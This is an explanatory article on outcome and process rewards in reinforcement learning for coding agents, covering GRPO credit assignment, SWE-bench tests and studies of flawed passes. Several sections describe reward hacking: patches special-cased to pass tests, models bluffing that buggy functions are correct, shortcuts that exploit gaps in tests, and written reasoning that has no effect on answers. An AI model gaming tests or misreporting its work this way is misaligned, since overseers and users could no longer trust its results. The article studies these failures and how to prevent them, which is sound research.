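# Outcome and process rewards in reinforcement learning for coding agents

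## What does it mean to reward the outcome or the process of a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository through tools. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a patch, the set of changes it proposes. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, which for coding agents usually means whether the patch passes a set of tests. A process reward depends on the steps the agent took, or the reasoning it wrote, before reaching that result.

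Most published training recipes use outcome rewards because the tests already exist, a machine can run them, and nobody has to decide in advance how a good programmer works. But a patch that passes the tests earns full reward whether the agent understood the bug, guessed, or misread the code and still changed the right line. Whether training then reinforces the guessing and misreading depends on what the reward measures and which steps receive credit for it.

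### From bug report to reward

Many training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code. A user opens an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that often includes tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 2,294 such pairs across 12 Python repositories, and later training collections adopted the format. They ran the developer's tests before and after applying the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check that a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it, check that the patch broke nothing else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. On average, an issue is 195 words long, a repository has 438,000 lines and a developer's fix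 is about 33 lines.

In a small invented example, a billing package has a function, `split_amount(total, n)`, that divides a sum in cents among n people. It computes `total // n`, a whole-number division that discards the remainder, and returns the result n times. A user complains that splitting a $10.00 invoice three ways gives three shares of $3.33, which is one cent short.

A competent agent searches for the code that splits invoices, opens the function, runs it on 1,000 cents and three people, and sees 333 three times. It works out that the division drops the remainder. Its patch gives one extra cent to each of the first `total % n` people (`%` computes the remainder), so the shares become 334, 333 and 333. It tries some other totals, runs the tests it can find, and submits. The full record of the attempt, including reasoning, commands and tool outputs, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

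The training system now applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. The fail-to-pass test splits 1,000 cents three ways and checks that the shares add up to 1,000. One of the pass-to-pass tests checks that 900 cents still split into 300 each. For a patch p, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, write the rule as

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all tests pass after applying } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

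The official SWE-bench procedure gives no partial credit. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out, it counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid patch equally as failures.

A single 0-or-1 reward gives very little information about a long attempt at a coding task. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with one such reward at the end of each attempt. In their run with the OpenHands agent software, an average attempt lasted about fifteen minutes, and the average number of turns (each a model response plus the tool calls it triggers) rose from 46.6 to 83.1 over training.

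### How one number reaches every step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Policy-gradient methods adjust that rule directly. The oldest and simplest is REINFORCE, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, present as the foundation for the rest. In slightly simplified notation, its update follows

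$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for the average reward that training is meant to raise, R for the reward of one attempt τ, and b for a baseline, roughly the model's expected reward on that task. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. Training moves them in that direction when the difference R − b, called the advantage, is positive, and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

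This formula shows the credit problem. The policy's probability for an attempt is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or word fragments) the model wrote in it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the formula multiplies every term by the same advantage.

Most coding-agent recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. It samples a group of G attempts at the same task, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives attempt i the advantage

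$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice bug eight times and four patches pass. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt gets −1. If only one patch had passed, it would have received about +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each. Rarer successes are therefore reinforced more strongly, whether they came from skill or luck. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task in that round. This happens often. In the OpenHands run of Du and colleagues, groups with uniform results made up 44.7% of the total in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last.

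GRPO then assigns the advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt and skips the tool outputs (*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In a passing attempt at the invoice bug, the search that found the function and the decisive edit get +1, but so do reading an irrelevant file and needlessly repeating an earlier command. If the agent instead finds the function and reproduces the bug but makes a mistake in the last line, the attempt fails and all of those steps get −1. *TRACE* (2026) similarly argues that, for tool-using agents in general, a shared advantage ranks a successful attempt above a failed one but cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within an attempt.

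Two things reduce this problem. First, equal advantages do not produce equal changes, because a token that the model was already nearly certain to write has little room to become more likely. Second, averaging across attempts cancels some of the misplaced credit. A detour that appears as often in failures as in successes is discouraged about as much as it is reinforced. GRPO relies on this averaging for credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps caused the success or failure. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories", so it may work less well for an attempt of eighty turns.

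*DeepSeekMath* also defines a version of GRPO with process rewards. A process reward model, which is a second model that scores individual steps, assigns a number to each step of each attempt. The method normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j\,:\,\mathrm{end}(j)\,\ge\,t} \tilde{r}_{i,j},$$

where end(j) is the position of the last token in step j and the tilde marks a normalised score. Take an attempt whose three steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.5. Tokens in the first step receive 1.0, tokens in the second receive 0 and tokens in the third receive 0.5. The steps now differ, although an early step still collects credit or blame for whatever follows it.

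When the two approaches were compared on mathematics using a small model (1.3 billion parameters), rewarding the process worked better than rewarding the outcome. Interest in process rewards still fell. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) attributes the decline to the models trained to score each step, which were less accurate and vulnerable to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing what the task intended), at a time when outcome-only training was producing strong results.

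### From text similarity to tests

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025), an early method for training on real repositories, rewarded a patch for resembling the developer's, without running the code. The model received the issue and the full text of the relevant files and answered in one response, without tools. A text-matching routine from Python's standard library compared the two patches and returned a reward between 0 and 1; an answer in the wrong format received −1. This is also an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer.

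When Wei and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training. The resulting model repaired 29.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 screened by human reviewers, compared with 34.8% for the model trained with the graded reward. Both models were given the right files. Wei and colleagues also noted that the graded reward measures similar text rather than equivalent behaviour, so it may steer a model away from a fix that works but looks different. On the invoice bug, a correct patch that hands out the spare cents in a loop could score below a wrong patch that shares most of its lines with the developer's.

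*DeepSWE* (Together AI and Agentica, July 2025) put the model in a working environment with a command line, a search tool, a file editor and a way to submit its patch. The reward was 1 if the patch passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training on about 4,500 tasks took six days on 64 GPUs and raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved on the first try from 23% to 42%. The training recipe also changed GRPO in several ways, including dropping the division by the standard deviation.

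One of those changes bears directly on flawed successes. The training ignored every attempt that ran out of time, steps or context before the agent submitted, even if its patch would have passed. Together AI explained that agents "may stumble upon correct patches and pass all tests without knowing", and that rewarding such attempts reinforces bad steps. For example, an agent might fix the bug within ten steps and then alter random files. In a comparison on a smaller model, this filter prevented or delayed a collapse of the training reward. The result suggests that rewarding lucky passes does harm, but the filter also removes long failures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lucky passes.

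The open recipes of 2026 mostly keep the test-based reward and add little to it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a reward of 1.0 if all tests pass and 0.0 otherwise, with no step-level reward and no language model as judge, over attempts of tens to hundreds of tool calls. *CodeMidas* (2026) also relies on running tests, which it synthesises, and uses no learned scorer. Other recipes add small penalties. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) subtracts up to 0.25 from the advantage of a turn that contains a tool error or an overlong response. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the tests are the only source of positive reward. A malformed call or an early exit subtracts 0.1, and a failed tool call subtracts 0.05, applied only to the tokens of the step that caused it. These penalties are a modest form of process reward, based on faults that a program can detect and not on whether the agent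 understood the bug.

When tests cannot run, a language model can grade the code instead. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does this for code repairs because most of its repair tasks lack an environment for running the code. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend test execution as the primary reward for resolving issues whenever tests exist, with other signals in a supporting role.

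### Progress, conduct and reasoning

Proposals to reward "the process" differ in what they mean by it. Some reward progress, meaning whether a step brought the agent closer to a fix. *SWE-MILE* (2026), for example, gives coding agents credit for reaching milestones. Progress can be measured by how much a step changes the probability that the attempt will end up passing the tests. Because this kind of measure relies on the tests, a step that produces a wrong patch counts as progress if the tests accept the patch.

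Others use "process" to mean the agent's conduct, such as whether it investigates before editing, tests its change and avoids loops. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) objects that a test-based reward treats two passing attempts the same even when one finds the fault efficiently and the other is full of redundant reads and needless test runs. It warns that a policy may learn to pad its attempts because the reward doesn't penalize length. Conduct can still change when the reward depends only on tests. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. Attempts also took 78% more turns. Some of this extra activity is checking and some may be padding, but the counts alone don't show which is which.

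The remaining sense of "process" is the model's reasoning, the chain of thought it writes before acting. One can check whether the beliefs in it are true and whether they support the patch. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, a method that scores the reasoning but rewards it only when the code passes its tests.

Good conduct, true beliefs and progress don't always occur together in ordinary work. Ruling out a plausible file that turns out not to contain the bug is good conduct, and every belief behind it may be true, yet it can barely change the chance of passing. A blind edit that happens to change the right line is progress, but it is neither good conduct nor based on true beliefs about the bug.

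### Four passing attempts at the same bug

The group of eight attempts at the invoice bug contained four passes. Suppose they went like this:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Patch | Conduct | Stated beliefs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reproduced the bug, saw that the division drops the remainder, spread the spare cents, checked other totals | Right | Good | True | 1 | +1 |
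| One-cent patch | Found the same cause, then added a single cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder | Wrong | Fair | True cause, but a false assumption that at most one cent is left over | 1 | +1 |
| Thrashing | Edited the invoice page before reading anything, undid that, ran the same command six times, cycled through rounding functions, finally spread the spare cents and submitted untested | Right | Poor | True by the end | 1 | +1 |
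| Misdiagnosis | Searched and tested in good order, but wrote that decimal rounding errors lose the cent, and replaced the line to avoid decimals | Right | Good | False: the function uses only whole numbers | 1 | +1 |

The one-cent patch fails on 1,001 cents, where two cents are left over and the shares add up to only 1,000. No hidden test covers that total. In a similar real case, Zhang and colleagues' audit of the SWE-Gym training collection describes a patch to the data library pandas that passed every original test but ignored one of the function's options. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that counted as a solution although it failed to raise an error that the developer's version raises. An agent can write such a patch by mistake. It would be reward hacking if the agent had instead written a special case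 for 1,000 cents and three people, copied from the user's complaint.

One extra test with 1,001 cents would reduce the one-cent patch's reward to 0 without anyone reading the trajectory. No test can do the same for the thrashing attempt or the misdiagnosis, because both can end in exactly the same patch as the careful attempt. Any reward that depends only on the patch must then score all three the same, whether it comes from tests, a text comparison or a model's judgment of the code. The misdiagnosis is a flawed positive, an attempt in which the agent reaches a correct result by unsound reasoning.

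Different process rewards would separate the four attempts differently. A progress reward would give little credit for the repeated commands in the thrashing attempt. It would give the decisive edit in the one-cent patch as much credit as the one in the careful attempt, because each makes a pass certain. A grader that scores conduct would mark down the thrashing attempt but approve of the misdiagnosis, in which the agent searched, tested and submitted in an orderly way. Catching the misdiagnosis requires comparing what the agent wrote about the code with what the code does. The error is harmless on this bug because replacing the line was the right fix anyway, but on the next report of a missing cent, the same belief could lead the agent to look for decimals in code that has none.

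## Does rewarding only passing patches reinforce flawed reasoning?

In the group of eight attempts at the invoice bug, the agent that blamed decimal rounding got the same advantage as the agent that understood the code. Whether training makes misdiagnosis more common depends on how often each kind of reasoning passes. The same update also lowers the probability of failed attempts, so if wrong diagnoses fail more often than right ones, the penalties for misdiagnosis can outweigh the rewards.

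### An early comparison on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome training, they sampled many solutions from the model, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model to imitate them. For process feedback, they either trained the model to imitate human-written solutions or trained a process reward model on human judgments of individual steps. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learned from final answers alone but gave a score after every step.

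Human raters then read 200 correct answers from each trained model and marked any wrong steps. The trace error is the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step, so it directly measures flawed positives.

| Training | How the final answer was picked from 96 samples | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training from a few examples in the prompt | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
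| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then outcome training | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Outcome training from a few examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation, then outcome training | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
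| Imitation, then training against the process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The paper's headline fall in trace error, from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two models. The 14.0% comes from a larger model in earlier work that had received only a few worked examples in its prompt, and the 3.4% comes from a model that imitated human solutions and then trained against the outcome reward model. The fall therefore does not measure the gain from process feedback over outcome feedback.

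The rows that differ only in outcome training are more informative. Among models that had first imitated human solutions, trace error was about the same with outcome training (12.1%) as without it (11.4%). The model that never saw the human solutions had a trace error of 19.8%, although its final answers were nearly as good. However, the raters often disagreed. The 12.1% would be 4.6% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 19.6% if one rater sufficed. With that much disagreement, these results can't rule out a modest effect of outcome training in either direction.

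Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This is probably because detecting mistakes helps a model predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, since mistakes usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the result may be specific to GSM8K. Where it holds, a model can learn to assess reasoning by training on many final-answer labels.

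### When sound reasoning passes more often

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, built a theorem about GRPO on the same regularity. ("Verifiable rewards" are outcome rewards that a program can compute.) They call a chain of thought correct, or sound, if it is logically accurate and complete. For a given task, let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the probability that a sound attempt passes, and β the probability that an unsound one does. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the mean reward is

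$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta,$$

and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). In a large group, GRPO subtracts μ from each reward and divides by σ. A sound attempt earns α on average and an unsound one β, which gives mean advantages of

$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

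If sound attempts pass more often than unsound ones (α > β), the sound attempts have a positive mean advantage and the unsound ones a negative mean advantage, whatever the value of p. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning steadily more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem also assumes that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both passes and failures.

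Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a bug use sound reasoning and pass 80% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and pass 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.82 and every failing attempt gets −1.22. The average advantage is about +0.41 for sound attempts and −0.41 for unsound ones.

A third of the passes in this example are flawed, and each is reinforced with the full +0.82. Unsound reasoning doesn't spread because more unsound attempts fail than pass, and the failures are penalized. For these penalties to offset the rewards for flawed passes, the two kinds of attempt must share a trait that the update makes less likely, such as a habit of editing before reading the code. If the model can produce the flawed passes without the flawed failures, the average over all unsound attempts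 no longer reliably indicates whether flawed reasoning will spread.

### When a shortcut passes more often

The formulas also apply when the inequality is reversed. Suppose that 90% of attempts at a hard bug are honest and pass half the time, while the other 10% use a shortcut that passes 95% of the time. The mean reward is 0.545. Honest attempts get a mean advantage of about −0.09, and shortcuts get about +0.81. GRPO then makes honest attempts less common because they fail more often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that if a base model has picked up biases in pre-training that happen to lead to right answers, training can reinforce incorrect reasoning.

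A shortcut can also win when sound reasoning beats unsound reasoning on average. In the example with pass rates of 80% and 40%, the unsound half might consist of two quite different habits:

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 80% | +0.41 |
| Careless | 40% | 25% | −0.71 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 100% | +0.82 |

The unsound attempts together still pass 40% of the time, so the theorem's inequality holds, but the shortcut gets the strongest reinforcement of the three. Suppose also that the pass rates stay fixed and that each small update changes a habit's share in proportion to its mean advantage. At first, careless attempts become rarer and the other two kinds become more common. The share of sound attempts rises from 50% to about 66%, then falls with further training. When it peaks, the shortcut accounts for a quarter of the attempts,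 the overall pass rate has reached 80%, and β has risen to equal α.

The claim that sound reasoning grows steadily has a weakness. Wen and colleagues expect β, the probability that unsound reasoning still produces a passing result, to fall during training as spurious connections weaken. But an outcome reward also favours the unsound methods that pass, which pushes β up. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the tests leave any unsound method with a high pass rate. A rise in sound reasoning early in a run is therefore weak evidence of how the run will end.

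A group in which every attempt passes gives no signal for or against any habit. If an agent passes a task 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will consist entirely of passes. Nearly half of those passes could be flawed, for example if half the attempts were sound and always passed while the other half were unsound and passed 90% of the time. The flaws would then persist mainly because the task had become too easy for the reward to distinguish them from sound work. On the invoice bug, the misdiagnosis leads to a correct patch every time, so the agent could learn to avoid it only from other tasks.

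### Experiments with known shortcuts

One can make the calculation more general by dropping the division into sound and unsound and asking how any measurable trait changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each attempt a trait score s, for example 1 if it uses a certain shortcut and 0 if it does not. They write ω for the ratio between the attempt's probability after an update and its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the task and the written output, the change in its average level T is

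$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how far natural selection shifts a population's average for a trait. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in attempts that the update makes more likely, whether or not it helped them succeed. In the example with 10% shortcuts, an update that multiplied each attempt's probability by one plus a tenth of its advantage would raise the shortcut's share to about 10.8%. A harmless mannerism that only skilled attempts happen to contain would spread in the same way.

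The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. Experiments can show whether researchers can estimate its terms in a real model, and which traits grow. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about what another person had answered. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10% to 90%, then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The covariance, estimated from sampled answers, closely matched the measured change. If the small model's own arithmetic was right less often than the hints, copying the hints passed more often than calculating, as in the shortcut example.

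Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly aims to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about how training produces misaligned behaviour with comparable measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

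*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the most direct test of the comparison between pass rates. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and must judge whether it is correct. If the model calls the function buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. If it calls the function correct, it receives a fixed reward without any check. When the function is buggy, the honest verdict is therefore riskier, because the model finds a valid counterexample only some of the time, while falsely calling the function correct is always rewarded.

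Let q be the model's success rate at honest attempts, r the reward for a success and b the reward for a bluff. Honest attempts earn qr on average, so by the same reasoning as before, GRPO should favour them when qr is greater than b. One of the code models found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. If each success earned a reward of 1, the reward for a bluff would have to be below 0.735 for GRPO to favour honest attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions, using two code models, grade-school mathematics problems that the model could decline to answer, and puzzles in the logic language Datalog. No run in which qr exceeded b ended in a collapse of honesty, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts on the relevant items.

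Below the threshold, the simple comparison was sometimes too pessimistic about honesty because q changes during training. The model gets better at honest attempts as long as it keeps making them, but bluffs make them less frequent. In one Datalog condition, honest attempts at first earned 95% as much as bluffs. Honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in every control run, where honest attempts were rewarded at random with the same initial average, so improving at them earned nothing extra.

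Other tasks in the training mix shift the threshold as well. On functions that really are correct, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it there pulls the model towards the same verdict on buggy functions. To first order, an update increases honesty when

$$\frac{\tilde{q}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where the tilde marks a success rate weighted towards the items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct functions. This pull is strong early in training and then fades. On code, runs slightly above the threshold therefore dropped to almost no honest verdicts before climbing back. Paying more for honesty helped only up to a point. When honest attempts earned three times as much as bluffs, the two code models called correct functions correct only 45% and 52% of the time.

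These results support the calculation but show that it leaves out how pass rates change during training and how training on one task changes behaviour on others. In the example with 50% and 95% pass rates, honest work earns 53% as much reward as the shortcut. In the Datalog condition where honesty recovered, it could do so only from ratios above a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95. If repository work behaved similarly, practice alone would not be enough for honesty to recover from a ratio of 0.53. Bottman and Oblomkov got better results by first training at a ratio above the threshold, then reducing the reward for honesty only after the model's success rate had risen. Training for a coding agent might similarly start with tasks on which the shortcut fails.

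How quickly a shortcut spreads also depends on how common it already is. In Bottman and Oblomkov's derivation, the expected push from one task is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward between honest verdicts and shortcuts, where h is the share of honest verdicts. A shortcut that appears in 1% of attempts gets about a twenty-fifth of the push it would get at 50%, and only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain it. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long time during training and then spread rapidly.

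### How the share of flawed passes changes in training

None of this shows whether sound reasoning passes more often than flawed reasoning in ordinary training, or how the share of flawed reasoning changes. Several groups have measured this in mathematics, using language models to judge the reasoning.

Wen and colleagues set out to settle a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Researchers usually measure success over several tries by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Earlier work had found that a base model, before any reinforcement learning, catches up with the trained model on this measure when K is large. That suggested training only made existing abilities more reliable. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were flawed positives, and proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer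 and the chain of thought are correct. With G sampled attempts of which D meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

If four of eight attempts have the right answer but only two of those four are sound, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 46%.

Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They used CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both correct reasoning and the right answer. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning, reading each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American competition for school students, the trained model kept a clear lead for every K up to 1,024. On two easier collections, the difference was much less apparent, and on Minerva, which contains many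 physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. The lead on AIME is good evidence that outcome training can increase sound reasoning, but the judge is a weak point. Trained models may write arguments that another model rates as more rigorous than they are, and the researchers checked only some of the verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers whose reasoning was sound. It rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning. Groups in which every answer was correct could explain part of this, because they provided no training signal to correct the remaining flaws. On the harder questions, the share of correct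 answers grew faster than the share of those answers with sound reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they counted a correct answer as flawed if it was reached with at least one logically invalid step, such as a guess or skipped reasoning. In three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, 20% to 40% of the correct answers on a mathematics training set were flawed. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed near 30%.

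Even if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, flawed passes become more common as accuracy rises. If accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% while 30% of correct answers remain flawed, flawed passes rise from 12% of all attempts to 24%. In the terms of the theorem, the ratio of sound to flawed passes is pα to (1 − p)β. This ratio stays the same only if sound reasoning did not become more common, or if unsound reasoning became more likely to pass relative to sound reasoning. The second possibility would be expected if training selects the unsound methods that work.

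The two studies differ in the starting model, the judge and the definition of a flaw, any of which could explain the different trends. Wen and colleagues count an argument as unsound if it is incomplete or contains a false step, but judges differ in how much detail they require. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical when asked to find flawed positives, and object to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

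### Penalising the flawed passes

Ding and colleagues next treated flawed passes as failures during training. The model ended with better results on AIME 2024 than one trained on answers alone, but it improved more slowly at first. When a model can rarely solve a problem properly, a flawed pass still contains some steps in the right direction, and removing its reward leaves the model little to learn from. Consistent with this, flawed passes were most common on problems the model seldom got right.

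Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization, therefore uses a penalty whose effect changes as the model improves. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer with flawed reasoning loses λ, which they set to 1, so it earns 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so a flawed pass has a positive advantage as long as failures outnumber sound passes. Its advantage turns negative once sound passes outnumber failures, without anyone having to schedule the change.

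In the example where half the attempts are sound, 40% of attempts are sound passes, 20% are flawed passes and 40% are failures. This mix is exactly at the turning point, so flawed passes get an advantage of 0, while sound passes get +1.12 and failures get −1.12. The mean advantage rises from +0.41 to +0.67 for sound attempts and falls from −0.41 to −0.67 for unsound ones.

A large model such as Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every attempt during training, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge. It received +1 or −1 for its verdict, and a penalty of up to 1 if it placed the error at the wrong step. The penalty discourages the judge from guessing that a solution is flawed without finding the flaw, which would itself be a flawed positive. Models trained with this judge had a lower share of flawed positives and did better than the outcome-only baseline at nearly every checkpoint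 on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their solutions did not get longer. However, Qwen3-32B supplied the judge's training labels, so the judge may have inherited that model's blind spots.

The penalty also requires a more accurate judge when the shortcut almost always passes. In the example where honest attempts pass half the time, they earn 0 on average under this scheme. Shortcuts that pass 95% of the time earn less than that only if the judge catches about 95% of the shortcuts that pass, even if it never flags an honest attempt. A judge that caught 80% would slow the shortcut's spread but not reverse it.

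### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Both mathematics studies treat the written reasoning as the route by which the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested that assumption. They cut off a model's chain of thought after each token, forced it to answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning, is

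$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big),$$

where T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, p_k is the probability of the answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after the full reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the answer is just as likely before the reasoning as after it, the value is 0, and the text had no measurable influence on the answer.

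For a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, another model, GPT-4o mini, receives the text with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A vague plan that never works anything out scores low because the model still needs the question to reach an answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a high-level plan with no intermediate results.

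Their proposed explanation is that the model can solve many of these tasks without written reasoning. They checked this by training it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct training gave similar or better accuracy. This fits a limiting case of the theorem. If the text doesn't influence the answer, sound and unsound text pass equally often, so α equals β and the outcome reward favors neither sound nor unsound reasoning.

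A little supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Imitating human solutions had similarly helped in the work of Uesato and colleagues. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and accuracy matched that of outcome-only training. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is true. The agent that blamed decimal rounding could score well on both, because it acted on that belief and a reader could have predicted its patch from what it wrote. Whether to reward written reasoning in code at all is a separate question, and doing so has its own risks.

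### From mathematics to repositories

Almost all of these measurements come from outside software engineering. Uesato et al., Wen et al. and Ding et al. trained models on mathematics, Soubki et al. on arithmetic, and Yu et al. mostly on puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov used code, but only single short functions. The theorem applies to any task with a 0-or-1 reward, so only the sizes of α and β remain uncertain for repositories.

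Pure guessing should succeed less often in coding than in mathematics. A wrong argument can easily reach the right whole number, but a patch has to change the right lines of a large program and keep dozens of existing tests passing. However, a coding agent can run its code and keep trying changes until the error message disappears, as the thrashing agent did with its rounding functions, so it can often pass without understanding the bug. Patches are also harder to check completely than mathematics answers, and in coding environments researchers have measured shortcuts that exploit gaps in the tests.

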